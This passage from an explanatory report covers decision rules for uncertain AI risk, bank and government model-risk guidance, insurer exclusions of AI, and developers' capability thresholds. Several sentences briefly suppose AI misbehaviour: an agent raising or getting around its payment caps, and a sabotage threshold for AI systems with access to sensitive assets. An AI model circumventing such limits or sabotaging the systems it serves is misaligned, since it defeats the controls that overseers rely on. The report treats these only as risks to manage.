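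Better tests can help more than additional ones. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) considers someone who doesn't know whether a model gives harmful replies to 1 in 1,000 prompts or to half as many. A clean result on 520 prompts multiplies the odds of the higher rate by only 0.77. If a team of skilled testers can draw harmful output from 90% of dangerous models but only 10% of safe ones, a single failed attempt by that team cuts the odds that the model is dangerous by a factor of nine. The ordinary test would need about 4,400 clean prompts to shift the odds as much. If the team also succeeded against 85% of safe models, its failure would cut the odds by only a third. Kaur's percentages are illustrative, and developers rarely know the success rate against safe models.

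With agents, the meaning of a clean record also depends on what happens after a failure. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers a dangerous task with four stages. Testers start an agent at each stage ten times, and it fails every time. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, testers can be 97.5% confident that it has at most a 1% chance of finishing the task within 169 attempts at individual stages. If the agent keeps its progress, they can make the same claim for only 10 attempts. Both figures assume that the agent is no more likely to succeed at a stage in real use than in the test.

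### Ellsberg's urn

When tests leave a wide range of possible probabilities, many people act more cautiously than they would if they knew the odds. *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961) drew attention to this with thought experiments. The best known uses an urn of 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. A person makes two choices between bets on the colour of one ball drawn from the urn, and each winning bet pays $100.

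| Choice | Bet | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Red | 1/3 |
| 1 | Black | Between 0 and 2/3 |
| 2 | Black or yellow | 2/3 |
| 2 | Red or yellow | Between 1/3 and 1 |

Many people bet on red in the first choice and on black or yellow in the second, so they take the known odds both times. No single set of probabilities can justify both bets. Someone who prefers red to black must think black has a probability below 1/3. Yellow then has a probability above 1/3, so red or yellow has a better than 2/3 chance of winning, and they should have chosen it in the second choice. Economists call the preference for known odds ambiguity aversion.

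Subjectivists regard the pattern as a mistake, and they have a good argument when both bets depend on the same draw. *On rereading Savage* (2021) considers a person who makes two such bets at once. Red together with "black or yellow" pays exactly $100 whatever happens, and so does black together with "red or yellow", so paying extra for the first pair would waste money. The preference is less obviously irrational when the person makes single bets on separate draws.

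*Ambiguous Contracts* (2023) describes another argument, from the decision theorist Howard Raiffa. A person can toss a coin to decide whether to bet on black or yellow. The chance of winning is then exactly 1/3, the same as for red, whatever the proportion of black to yellow. Critics doubt that this removes the unknown odds, because the person faces them again once the coin has landed. The method also requires being able to bet on either colour, and a company that buys an AI model can't toss a coin to decide whether to profit from the model being safe or from it being dangerous.

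Ambiguity aversion can also make new information unwelcome. Someone who has bet on "black or yellow" has a 2/3 chance of winning. If they learn that the ball isn't yellow, their chance could be anything from 0 to 2/3. *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality* (2020) examines how this can lead a person to abandon a plan they made before learning anything.

Ellsberg observed that the choices were deliberate and orderly. He wrote that people acted as if the worst were "somewhat more likely" than they really thought, though they didn't expect it. *Daniel Ellsberg on the Ellsberg Paradox* (Zappia, 2015) traces Ellsberg's philosophical defence of this behaviour.

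Experiments show that people vary widely in how they respond to unknown probabilities. *Ever since Ellsberg* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2026) analysed the choices of 154 people who divided money among three outcomes, one with a known probability of 1/3 and two with unknown probabilities. On average, they were mildly averse to ambiguity. A standard model of ambiguity aversion was the better fit for 43% of them, and a model with a single set of probabilities was the better fit for 45%. *An Ellsberg paradox for ambiguity aversion* (Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang, 2022) reports a laboratory version of Ellsberg's experiment in which people still made the usual choices in a setting where the classical theories of ambiguity aversion could not explain them. How people behave is therefore a weak guide to what an organisation should do.

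An organisation has better reasons to be cautious. It may use the same system millions of times, so one unknown error rate affects every use. The seller of a model may also know more about its error rate than the buyer does.

### One decision under several rules

Suppose a developer is deciding whether to release a model. Serious harm would cost £100 million, and its probability is between 0.1% and 5%. Full release yields £2 million before subtracting the cost of any harm. A restricted release, with fewer users and tools, yields £1.2 million and cuts the probability of harm by 90%. Delay yields nothing. If *p* is the probability of harm under full release, the expected result in £ million is 2 − 100*p* for full release and 1.2 − 10*p* for restricted release. Regret is the gap between an option's expected result and the best expected result at the same probability.

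| | *p* = 0.1% | *p* = 0.5% | *p* = 5% | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | **1.90** | **1.50** | −3.00 | 3.70 |
| Restricted release | 1.19 | 1.15 | **0.70** | **0.71** |
| Delay | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.90 |

To maximise expected value, the developer needs a single average probability of harm. If that average is 0.5%, the developer should release the model, because release has an expected value of 1.5, compared with 1.15 for restriction. Restriction becomes the better choice once the average passes 0.89%.

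The maximin rule, which the statistician Abraham Wald studied, picks the option with the best worst case. If the worst case means the highest probability of harm, 5%, then release has an expected loss of £3 million and restriction an expected gain of £0.7 million, so the developer should restrict. A developer who looked at the worst outcome instead would assume that the harm happens and choose delay. Restriction would then rank below even release, because both end in a £100 million loss and release earns more first. This second version of maximin ignores reductions in the probability of a disaster, so it is a poor rule for most safety decisions.

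Minimax regret, which Savage proposed in 1951, picks the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. The developer should again restrict, because it would then give up at most £0.71 million, compared with £3.7 million if it released a model that turned out to be dangerous. For two options whose results change linearly with the unknown probability, this rule amounts to using the midpoint of the range, which here is 2.55%, well above 0.89%. *Using Ordinal Voting to Compare the Utilitarian Welfare of a Status Quo* (2024) derives the same midpoint rule for a choice between policies.

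A developer can also work with the whole range of probabilities, from 0.1% to 5%. Restriction is better than delay across the whole range, so the developer can rule out delay. Neither release nor restriction is better across the whole range, so the developer has to decide how much weight to give each end. Restriction is better than release if the 5% end gets a weight of more than about 16%.

*Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025) observes that maximin is often too conservative. Both maximin and minimax regret also depend heavily on the highest plausible probability. If that were 1.5%, minimax regret would lead to full release, but maximin would still lead to restriction. Below 0.89%, both would lead to release. Neither rule requires an average, but somebody still has to justify the 5% upper limit, and people who want a particular answer can argue for a wider or narrower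 range.

### Precaution and the burden of proof

Under the precautionary principle, people should guard against serious harm before they have proof of it. In a moderate version, which governments adopted in the Rio Declaration of 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. The developer therefore can't reject restrictions merely because nobody knows the probability of harm, but whether restriction is cost-effective still depends on that probability. Restriction costs £0.8 million in lost benefits and prevents £0.45 million of expected harm if the probability is 0.5%, or £4.5 million if it is 5%.

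Stronger versions forbid an activity until its supporters show that it is safe. If "safe" means that there is no realistic chance of harm, the developer must delay, even though a restricted release is better at every probability in the range.

Critics such as the legal scholar Cass Sunstein object that precaution ignores the harm of not acting. For example, the organisation's staff make 3,000 mistakes a year, while the chatbot would make 1,200 if the estimate of 0.05% is right. Customers may therefore face 1,800 extra mistakes for every year the organisation spends proving that the chatbot meets its limit.

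*Using Ordinal Voting* shows that this problem is built into maximin. If the worst plausible result of a new policy is worse than the known result of the old one, the rule selects the old one, however favourable the rest of the evidence is. At the upper bound of 0.24%, the chatbot would make about 5,700 mistakes a year, so under maximin the organisation keeps the staff. Minimax regret compares how much worse each choice could turn out than the alternative. The 95% lower bound on the chatbot's error rate is about 0.003%, or 60 mistakes a year. If the two bounds mark the plausible range, switching to the chatbot could cause about 2,700 extra mistakes and keeping the staff could cause about 2,900, so minimax regret narrowly favours switching.

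The objection is convincing against precaution that treats the present situation as harmless. It is weaker when the new activity could cause a catastrophe and its benefits are modest. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner defends precaution within such limits. He would apply maximin where people have no reliable probabilities, care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and could face unacceptable outcomes under the other options. Those conditions might hold for a model that could help to start a pandemic, but they don't hold for a chatbot whose mistakes cost £50.

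When evidence is scarce, the result often depends on who has the burden of proof. One mistake in 2,000 answers is compatible with error rates from about 0.003% to 0.24%. The organisation would therefore fail if it had to show that the chatbot meets the 0.1% limit, and a critic would fail if they had to show that it breaches the limit.

*Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) describes the same pattern in medicine. Researchers commonly compare a new treatment with the existing one and recommend the existing one unless a statistical test rejects the hypothesis that the two are equally good, so a promising treatment can be passed over simply because its trial was small. *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (2026) defines regret as the chance of choosing the wrong treatment multiplied by the loss from that choice.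 By this measure, a small chance of a large loss can matter more than a large chance of a trivial one, which a fixed standard of proof does not allow for.

The burden of proof can also be a matter of degree. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026) describes a rule from the economist Aleksey Tetenov that gives more weight to the regret from one kind of mistake. A planner who weights both kinds equally adopts whichever option looks better in the data, while one who gives more weight to wrongly adopting the new option requires it to look better by some margin. For normally distributed estimates, requiring significance at the customary 5% level amounts to giving about 100 times as much weight to wrongly adopting something as to wrongly rejecting it. That ratio may be reasonable for software that controls an aircraft, but it would be hard to justify for a chatbot that replaces error-prone staff.

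### Robust Decision Making

The rules so far take the options and the range as given. In Robust Decision Making, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed for long-term policy problems, analysts start with the options and search for the conditions under which each would fail. They run every option through many possible futures, look for what the failures have in common, improve the options and repeat the process. They look for a choice that does acceptably well in most futures, even if it is the best in few of them.

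For the developer, this means questioning the other numbers as well as the probability of harm. Restriction looked safe because it cut that probability by 90%. At the 5% end of the range, restriction would be worse than delay if the true reduction were below 76%, or if harm cost more than £240 million. The developer should therefore test whether users can get around the restrictions, and it could improve the plan by adding a way to withdraw the model quickly.

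Climate researchers have used a related method. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) tested 100 policies in each of 100 possible states of the world and chose the policy with the smallest maximum regret. It also considered choosing by average regret, which relies on probabilities because an average treats all scenarios as equally likely unless someone assigns weights.

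This kind of search covers only the futures that analysts include, so an option may look robust only because they left out a scenario in which it fails.

### Waiting for evidence

Delay can be worth more than the zero in the table if the developer uses the time to learn something. Suppose the developer's average estimate of 0.5% reflects a 92% chance that the probability of harm is 0.1% and an 8% chance that it is 5%. If the developer knew which probability was correct, it would release in the first case and restrict in the second, for an expected £1.80 million. Acting now yields an expected £1.50 million, so the information is worth up to £0.30 million.

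Waiting also uses up time in which the model could be useful. Suppose the benefits and the risk of harm build up evenly over the product's life, and conclusive evidence arrives a tenth of the way through, whatever the developer does.

| Plan | Expected value (£ million) | Value if *p* is 5% (£ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Release permanently | 1.50 | −3.00 |
| Delay, then choose | 1.62 | 0.63 |
| Restrict, then choose | 1.74 | **0.70** |
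| Release, then choose | **1.77** | 0.33 |

The last plan works only if the developer can reverse the release. A company that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it, although it can't undo harm that has already happened. If it publishes the model's weights (the learned values that make the model work), other people can keep copies, and the release is permanent. A developer that expects to learn more should therefore be willing to give up some expected value to keep its choice open. Restricting the model first lowers expected value by only £0.03 million compared with a reversible release, and it more than doubles the result if the model turns out to be dangerous.

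Waiting for weak evidence may not be worthwhile. If the developer's test missed half of the dangerous models, the information would be worth half as much, and delaying release to get it would yield £1.49 million, slightly less than permanent release. A restricted release while the test ran would still be worthwhile.

Delay doesn't necessarily remove the risk either. Ziosi and colleagues point out that developers often use their most advanced systems internally before anyone outside has access, and that outsiders know little about how developers decide to do this. The table's value of zero for a postponed release holds only if the developer also stops using the model internally. Delay can also cause irreversible harm, for example when a patient dies before a useful medical system becomes available.

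### Does expected value hide weak evidence?

A common objection to expected value is that an average probability of 0.5% leads to the same choice whether it comes from 50,000 past cases or from a guess. Manski criticises policy analysts for "incredible certitude", meaning exact predictions that rest on weak assumptions, and argues that scientists and the public reward it. Ziosi and colleagues similarly warn that a single risk score can hide uncertainty and appear more precise than the evidence supports.

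The objection is partly mistaken, because weak evidence does change an expected-value calculation when the developer can wait to learn more. More evidence is worth almost nothing if 50,000 cases show that the probability of harm is 0.5%, but it is worth up to £0.30 million if 0.5% is a weighted average of two possible values, 0.1% and 5%. A developer that compares only immediate release, restriction and delay leaves this value out because it hasn't listed the option of gathering evidence before deciding.

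The objection is stronger when people can't agree on the average. Suppose the developer's own experts put it at 0.3% and outside reviewers put it at 2%. Maximising expected value would mean release at the first figure and restriction at the second. The developer could average the two to get 1.15%, but this would hide the fact that the choice depends on whose judgement it trusts. The case for full release depends on an estimate below 0.89%. The statement of strength of knowledge that Wilson and colleagues recommend would help the board judge how much evidence supports such an estimate, although it wouldn't show which experts are right.

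## How banks, public bodies and insurers set limits on AI risk

US banks had official guidance on unreliable models long before they used chatbots. Banks use models to decide whom to lend to and how much money to set aside for losses. Supervisors therefore expect them to manage model risk, which in banking means the potential for loss from decisions based on a model's output. Government departments and insurers began setting limits for AI more recently.

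### US guidance on model risk

The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued *Guidance on Model Risk Management*, also known as SR 11-7, in 2011. They identified two main causes of model risk, which were errors in the model itself and people misusing a sound model or misunderstanding its limits. They expected the risk to increase with a model's complexity, "higher uncertainty about inputs and assumptions", wider use and larger potential impact.

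The two agencies accepted that every model is somewhat uncertain and inaccurate because it simplifies reality. They suggested that a bank could make a model's output more conservative, give the output less weight, or use the model only alongside others. Board members were to make sure that model risk stayed within their tolerance, but the agencies gave no figure for that tolerance.

On 17 April 2026 the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced this guidance with a new text, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2. It uses four terms:

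- Inherent risk comes from the model itself, including its assumptions, its complexity and the quality of its data.
- Exposure is how much the model's output matters to the bank's decisions. A bank can measure it, for example by the size of the loan portfolio that the model affects.
- Purpose is what the bank uses the model for. Models that help to meet regulatory requirements or manage financial risk generally count as riskier than others.
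- Materiality is exposure and purpose taken together.

A bank judges a model's overall risk by considering its inherent risk in light of its materiality. If a model is immaterial, the bank may only need to record it, monitor its performance and watch for changes that would make it material. A more material model needs more rigorous oversight.

The new text gives uncertainty less prominence, linking inherent risk to a model's complexity and to the number and importance of its assumptions, and no longer listing uncertainty about those assumptions as a separate factor. The agencies also dropped the instruction to board members about tolerance, though they still expect a bank to compare a model's results with performance thresholds that the bank sets. They narrowed the definition of model risk from "adverse consequences" to adverse financial consequences, so a model's wrongful rejection of a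 borrower may count only if the mistake costs somebody money.

The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it is not binding. Supervisors won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they can still act against illegal or unsafe practices that result from poor management of model risk.

### One model with two uses

Suppose a bank has a model that estimates each borrower's chance of default. One department uses it to choose which 5,000 customers get a reminder before their next payment. Another uses it to decide how much to set aside for losses on $2 billion of loans.

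| | Payment reminders | Money set aside for losses |
|---|---|---|
| Inherent risk | Same model, data and assumptions | Same model, data and assumptions |
| Exposure | 5,000 cheap messages | $2 billion of loans |
| Purpose | Customer service | Managing the bank's financial risk |
| Materiality | Low | High |

Conditions could change as they did for the LendingClub loans described earlier, where models still ranked borrowers about as well as before but the default rate rose from 15.6% to 23.3%. The reminders would still go to the right customers, because choosing them depends only on the ranking. But if the bank loses 60% of the value of each loan that defaults, the other department would set aside $187.2 million for losses of $279.6 million, leaving a gap of $92.4 million.

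If the bank had made a cautious adjustment of the kind suggested in 2011 and assumed a default rate of 20%, it would have set aside $240 million and closed more than half of the gap. But if the original estimate had been right, the adjustment would have tied up $52.8 million that the bank could have lent. Neither version of the guidance specifies how large such an adjustment should be.

Separating inherent risk from materiality lets the bank keep using the model to send reminders while it restricts the model's use in loss estimates and recalibrates it. The two aren't fully separate, because using a model beyond its intended purpose adds uncertainty and risk, as the Federal Reserve warns. If the developers built this model only to rank borrowers, nobody may have checked the probabilities that the loss estimates depend on.

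### Why the guidance leaves out generative AI

The 2026 guidance covers traditional statistical models and AI models, but a footnote excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", and leaves each bank to decide on suitable controls for them. For example, the guidance applies to a neural network that scores loan applications but not to a generative chatbot that answers questions about those loans.

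The footnote can be read as an admission that the usual methods of validation don't fit generative models. Outcomes analysis, a central part of validation under the guidance, compares a model's output with what later happened. A bank can do this with 10,000 predicted defaults, but not with 10,000 letters to customers, since there may be many good ways to write each one. Banks also buy most generative models from outside developers. The agencies acknowledge that suppliers may not reveal a model's code, data or methods, but they still expect banks to validate the models they buy if those models fall within the guidance's scope.

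The exclusion may also change less than it seems. Both the 2011 and 2026 guidance define a model as something that produces quantitative estimates, and a chatbot that writes letters doesn't obviously do that. The exclusion matters more when a bank uses a language model to produce a number, such as a score for a loan application. The bank could test those scores against later defaults, as it does with other credit models, so the novelty of the technology is a weaker reason for excluding this use.

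The other reading is that the agencies have left a gap where uncertainty is greatest. Banks have detailed guidance for models whose errors they can count, but little for AI agents that can move money. The American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* complains that bankers must resolve many concerns about agents themselves. Another, *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, argues that banks are still obliged to deal with the risks.

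Both readings are partly right. There is a good case for leaving out outcomes analysis until somebody has a version that works for open-ended text. The case for leaving out everything else is weaker, because even without a measured error rate, a bank can keep a list of its generative models, have independent experts challenge how staff use them, and look for weaknesses that several of them share.

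When the agencies announced the exclusion, they also promised to ask the public "in the near future" about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI (OCC, *Model Risk Management*, 2026). They do not appear to have published this request for information by early December 2026.

By June, supervisors had begun asking banks about AI during routine examinations (PYMNTS, *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI*, 2026). In September, an association of state supervisors, whose members oversee about 79% of US banks, published questions and risk tiers for examiners to use (Pape, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, 2026). Opinions differ on whether this is enough. Harker argues that examiners already have some usable tools (*Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, 2026). A group of attorneys general wants Congress to go in the opposite direction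 from the federal agencies (Pape, *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, 2026).

### Judging an agent by what it can do

In November 2026 the OCC published a framework for its examiners that mainly covers generative and agentic AI. The bulletin announcing it, *Super Intelligence* (2026), takes its title from the US government's new name for all AI. The framework creates no new duties for banks, as Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) notes, but it indicates what examiners may ask about.

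OCC (2026) suggests classifying each use of AI by the consequences of failure, how much power to act the bank has given it, and how closely people oversee it. Technical sophistication matters less, so a simple rule-based program that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with drafts. The April guidance covers neither, because it excludes both rule-based programs and generative AI.

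This approach suits uncertain systems because a bank often knows the possible consequences better than the probability of failure. It may not know how often an agent will send a payment to the wrong account, but if it caps payments at $500 each and 20 a day, it can lose at most $10,000 a day through them. The cap works only if the agent can't raise it or get around it. According to Morrison Foerster, the framework also distinguishes a person who approves an action beforehand from one who watches and can step in. A person watching might catch a mistake in time among 20 payments a day, but probably not among 20,000.

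Examiners may also check whether a bank monitors both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm. A system can perform well on average and still risk a disaster that the organisation couldn't survive, as with the chatbot that had a 0.3% chance of leaking customer records.

The OCC does not require banks to set a separate risk appetite for AI, though a board may choose to have one. It argues that AI adds to risks that banks already manage, such as fraud and bad loans, so a bank can account for AI's contribution within its existing limits. This avoids counting the same loss twice and keeps the decision with the people who understand each business.

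But separate limits can miss a failure that several departments share, because each department's own risk is the same whether or not the failures are linked. Suppose a bank uses AI in five departments, each with a 2% chance a year of a failure that costs $10 million, and the bank can absorb $25 million. If the failures are independent, the chance that three or more departments fail in the same year, and so exceed that amount, is about 1 in 13,000. If all five rely on the same model and always fail together, the chance is 1 in 50.

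To address this problem in traditional models, the agencies' April guidance recommends that banks also assess the models' combined risk, including risk from shared data or assumptions. The November framework says that banks do not have to add up their AI risk. That is hard to justify, because a bank is more likely to use a supplier's general-purpose model in several departments than a credit model built for one kind of loan.

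### What boards are asked to decide

In June 2026, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), whose 2013 principles on risk appetite were discussed earlier, proposed 12 "sound practices" for financial firms that adopt AI. Under the proposals, directors and senior managers would keep the use of AI in line with the firm's business model, strategy and risk appetite. In a presentation, the FSB adds that they would consider AI risks when setting risk appetite and tolerance, but it does not tell them how much risk to take.

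The FSB's proposals deal with uncertainty mostly through controls. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *FSB consults on sound practices for responsible adoption of AI* (2026), firms would test and monitor AI more closely where the stakes are higher. If they can't explain how a system reaches its results, they would choose a more explainable one where feasible or add other safeguards. For example, a bank might use a simple credit model whose decisions it can explain, or keep a complex one and have staff review every rejection.

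FSB (2026) does not intend the practices to become an international standard, and did not write them to address recent risks from the most advanced models. It asked respondents whether it had struck the right balance between AI in general and newer forms such as agents, and planned to publish a final version in October 2026.

GFMA (2026), a response from an association of large financial firms, asked the board not to turn the practices or its case studies into detailed rules, and welcomed the recognition that not adopting AI can create risks. The association's members have an interest in flexible rules, but the point about not adopting AI is sound. A bank that keeps a slow fraud check because it doubts a new model is still exposed to the frauds that the old check misses.

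British bank supervision is closer to the US approach of 2011. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, issued principles on model risk in 2023 that took effect a year later. The PRA expects a bank's board to set an appetite for model risk, and it allows for adjustments where a model's output doesn't reflect some uncertainty. Unlike the US definitions, the PRA's definition of a model includes models with qualitative outputs. A language model that writes text can therefore fall within the British principles more easily, although it is just as hard to validate in practice.

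| | What the board decides | Treatment of uncertainty | Numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| FSB proposals | How AI fits the firm's strategy and appetite | More testing and oversight where stakes are higher | No numerical limits in the published summaries |
| PRA principles | The bank's appetite for model risk | Independent validation and adjustments to output | Each bank sets its own |
| UK Government's toolkit | The department's appetite for AI risk | A score based on data, tests and expert judgement | Bands for likelihood and impact |

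A board can only set a sensible limit if somebody in the organisation understands the system. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates firms' conduct, surveyed 118 UK financial firms in 2024. Of these, 84% had named someone accountable for AI, but 46% said they only partly understood the AI they used. The survey results don't show how many firms had set a risk appetite for AI. Measuring that would also require separating firms that only mention a risk appetite in a policy from those that can switch a system off when it exceeds a limit.

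### Scoring risks in government departments

The UK Government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026) gives more numbers than the guidance for banks. It is a voluntary starting point for teams that build, buy or use AI. It recommends that, if possible, a department's board approve the appetite for AI risk. A team scores the likelihood and impact of each risk from 1 to 5 and multiplies the two scores. The table gives the bands for likelihood and for financial loss.

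| Score | Likelihood | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 5% | Under £10,000 |
| 2 | 5% to 20% | £10,000 to £50,000 |
| 3 | 20% to 50% | £50,000 to £200,000 |
| 4 | 50% to 80% | £200,000 to £1 million |
| 5 | Over 80% | Over £1 million |

The bands are easy to use and give people from different professions a common scale. They also make it harder to call a risk "unlikely" without committing to a range. But the scores can rank risks in the wrong order. A 4% chance of losing £100 million scores 1 × 5 = 5, while a 30% chance of losing £20,000 scores 3 × 2 = 6. The expected loss is £4 million for the first risk and £6,000 for the second.

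The problem is worst for rare disasters, because the lowest band covers everything from 5% down to zero. Britain's limit for a worker's risk of death is 1 in 1,000 a year, so a risk 40 times as high (4%) would still get the lowest likelihood score. The toolkit includes harm to people among its categories of risk, but its table of impacts has no entry for death or injury. A department would have to add its own scale before using the scores for a system that helps to send out ambulances, for example.

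The likelihood bands also don't specify a time period. A 4% chance of failure each year scores 1, but over ten years the chance of at least one failure is about 34%, which scores 3. Two teams that agree on the yearly chance of failure could therefore give the same system different scores if they used different periods.

The toolkit notes the lack of historical data and recommends combining whatever records exist with model tests, trials and expert judgement, but the result is still a single score. Suppose experts' estimates of the chance of a £500,000 loss range from 3% to 60%, which correspond to scores of 4 and 16. If the team chooses the middle likelihood band and records 12, the board won't see that the experts disagreed. Wilson and colleagues' advice on stating uncertainty would suggest recording both ends of the range, which takes little extra work and helps the board decide whether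 to pay for more evidence.

### What an appetite statement leaves undefined

Once a team has its scores, it compares them with the department's risk appetite. The toolkit offers sample appetite statements for nine kinds of risk at five levels, from "averse" to "eager". These illustrate how such statements work, but they are templates for departments to adapt, so they don't show what any department has agreed to accept.

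At the "cautious" level, a department would accept only projects with "little chance of any significant impact to the rights of individuals", of unfair discrimination or of unfair market conditions. The benefits must also outweigh the risk, and the department must take steps to reduce it. This rules out, for example, a system known to reject disabled applicants unfairly. In harder cases, the department still has to decide how small a "little" chance is, what makes an impact significant, and whether a benefit to most users can outweigh harm to a few.

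If read literally, some of the wording would allow a project with a moderate chance of harming people at the strictest level of risk appetite but not at the second strictest. For harm to people and the environment, a department at the strictest level, "averse", has zero appetite for projects with a "high chance of repercussions". At the next level, "minimal", it accepts only projects with a low chance. This is presumably a drafting mistake, but a department that copied the "averse" wording would have a policy that allowed more risk than its board intended.

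A department can make such a statement usable by adding a measurement and an action. For a chatbot that answers questions about benefits, it could decide that the chatbot may get no more than 1 in 500 questions wrong for any language group, and that staff will take over a group's questions if the chatbot breaches that limit. By the rule of three, the department would need about 1,500 correct answers in a row from a group to be 95% confident that the limit holds. If speakers of one language ask only 300 questions a year, that would take five years. The department would have to write test questions in that language, have staff check the answers, or admit that it doesn't know whether the chatbot meets the limit.

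The UK Government calls defining risk appetite the most challenging part of any such toolkit. It also warns that without clear, measurable levels, teams will run into obstacles that eventually stifle innovation. This is plausible because a manager who can't tell whether a project is allowed may find it safer to refuse. But a vague statement can also let an enthusiastic team describe almost any risk as cautious.

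### When insurers exclude AI

An insurer can express its risk appetite more clearly, because it has to decide whether to offer cover and at what price. In 2025, the American insurers AIG, Great American and WR Berkley asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI from policies they sell to companies, according to the article in The Decoder cited earlier. WR Berkley's proposed exclusion would apply to claims over any actual or alleged use of AI. The requests did not themselves withdraw cover, and AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions at that point.

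Insurers limit AI risk largely because they fear linked claims. Suppose an insurer covers 100 companies, each with a 2% chance a year of losing £1 million because of an AI error. It expects to pay £2 million a year whether or not the claims are linked. It also wants enough money to pay all claims in 99.5% of years, and each year it pays 10% of whatever it holds beyond the expected £2 million.

| | Independent claims | All claims arrive together |
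|---|---|---|
| Expected claims | £2 million | £2 million |
| Money needed for 99.5% of years | £6 million | £100 million |
| Cost of holding the extra money | £0.4 million | £9.8 million |
| Price per company | £24,000 | £118,000 |

A company that expects to lose £20,000 a year might pay £24,000 to avoid a sudden loss of £1 million, but few would pay £118,000. If the insurer doesn't know whether the companies depend on the same model, it doesn't know which price is right, and it could go bankrupt if it charges the lower one. Refusing cover may then be sensible even if the average risk is small. An insurer could instead cap each payment at £100,000. It would then need only £10 million, but each company would bear 90% of its £1 million loss.

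Insurers would find it easier to set prices if they had better records of past claims. American Banker's article on unanswered questions cites a report by Gallagher Re and MIT, which found that US lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025 and that standard policies leave significant gaps in cover. To calculate a premium, an insurer needs to know how many claims to expect for each company it covers and how large they will be. The growth rate provides neither figure. It could describe a rise from 10 lawsuits to 108 or from 100 to 1,078, and the number of companies using generative AI also rose sharply.

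When an insurer excludes AI from a policy, the loss moves back to the company that uses the AI, or to its customers if the company can't pay. If a company can bear a £3 million loss itself and its insurer would pay another £5 million, it can survive a loss of £8 million. Once the policy excludes AI, it can survive an AI loss of only £3 million. Unless it finds other cover, it should lower its limits or change how it uses the system, even though the system is no more dangerous than before.

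Some insurers do offer cover for AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI products since 2018, and in 2025 the company Armilla began offering policies, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, for losses from AI tools that perform badly. Insurers must first measure how well the AI performs. Suppose tests show that a chatbot answers 95% of questions correctly, and the policy pays for losses if accuracy falls below 90%. The insurer can estimate how often similar systems have deteriorated that much, and can refuse to cover a chatbot that does badly in the tests.

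The company is still exposed to the 5% of answers that were wrong from the start. It also has to show that accuracy fell. If it checks 100 answers and finds 88 correct, the insurer could reasonably dispute the claim, because a chatbot that was still 90% accurate would score 88 or lower about 30% of the time. The policy therefore needs to specify how many answers to check and who marks them. For a general-purpose agent with thousands of possible tasks, the two sides would first have to agree on what counts as performing well.

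## How AI developers set thresholds for dangerous capabilities

Much like those insurers, the developers of the most capable models can't list everything people may ask a model to do, so they can't add up its risk task by task. Instead, most of them use capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability at which the developer must take a predefined action. For example, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has a threshold for models that could significantly help people who have basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons.

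A capability threshold is a proxy for a risk threshold, such as Britain's limit of a 1 in 100,000 chance per year for nuclear accidents that kill 100 or more people. Developers prefer capability thresholds because capabilities are easier to measure than risk. They can test a model on laboratory problems before its release, but they can't observe how many people would use it to attempt an attack. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, recommend that companies use risk thresholds to set capability thresholds, and then base most decisions on the capability thresholds. Developers have mostly set their capability thresholds without using risk thresholds.

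### What a capability threshold leaves out

Suppose a developer has a model that could help someone make a weapon. The developer can release it to the public, or release it with weaker safeguards to only a hypothetical 500 laboratories so that they can do legitimate research.

| | Public release | Laboratories only |
|---|---|---|
| People who try to misuse the model each year | 200 | 1 |
| Chance of getting past the safeguards | 5% | 50% |
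| Chance of completing every other step | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Expected attacks a year | 0.01 | 0.005 |

The restricted release has 200 times fewer would-be attackers but only halves the expected number of attacks, because people in laboratories already have more of the skills and equipment needed for an attack. If an attack from a laboratory would also kill ten times as many people, the restricted release would cause five times as many expected deaths. Both releases use the same model, so a threshold based only on the model's ability can't distinguish them.

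Anthropic's thresholds include some of the missing factors. The sabotage threshold covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets, so it depends on how a system is used as well as what it can do. Another threshold sets a level of severity, since it concerns new weapons that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. But none of the thresholds includes a probability of harm.

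### Four frameworks compared

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* and Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* also link a model's capabilities to the actions its developer takes. The table gives the date of each version it describes.

| Developer | What triggers action | What follows | How it handles doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (July 2026) | A listed ability or use, such as help with weapons or automated research | Planned safeguards and a public account of the remaining risk | Written arguments about risk, with outside review in some cases |
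| OpenAI (April 2025) | "High" ability to amplify existing routes to severe harm, or "Critical" ability to open new ones | Safeguards before release at High, and also during development at Critical | Can treat a model as High without conclusive evidence |
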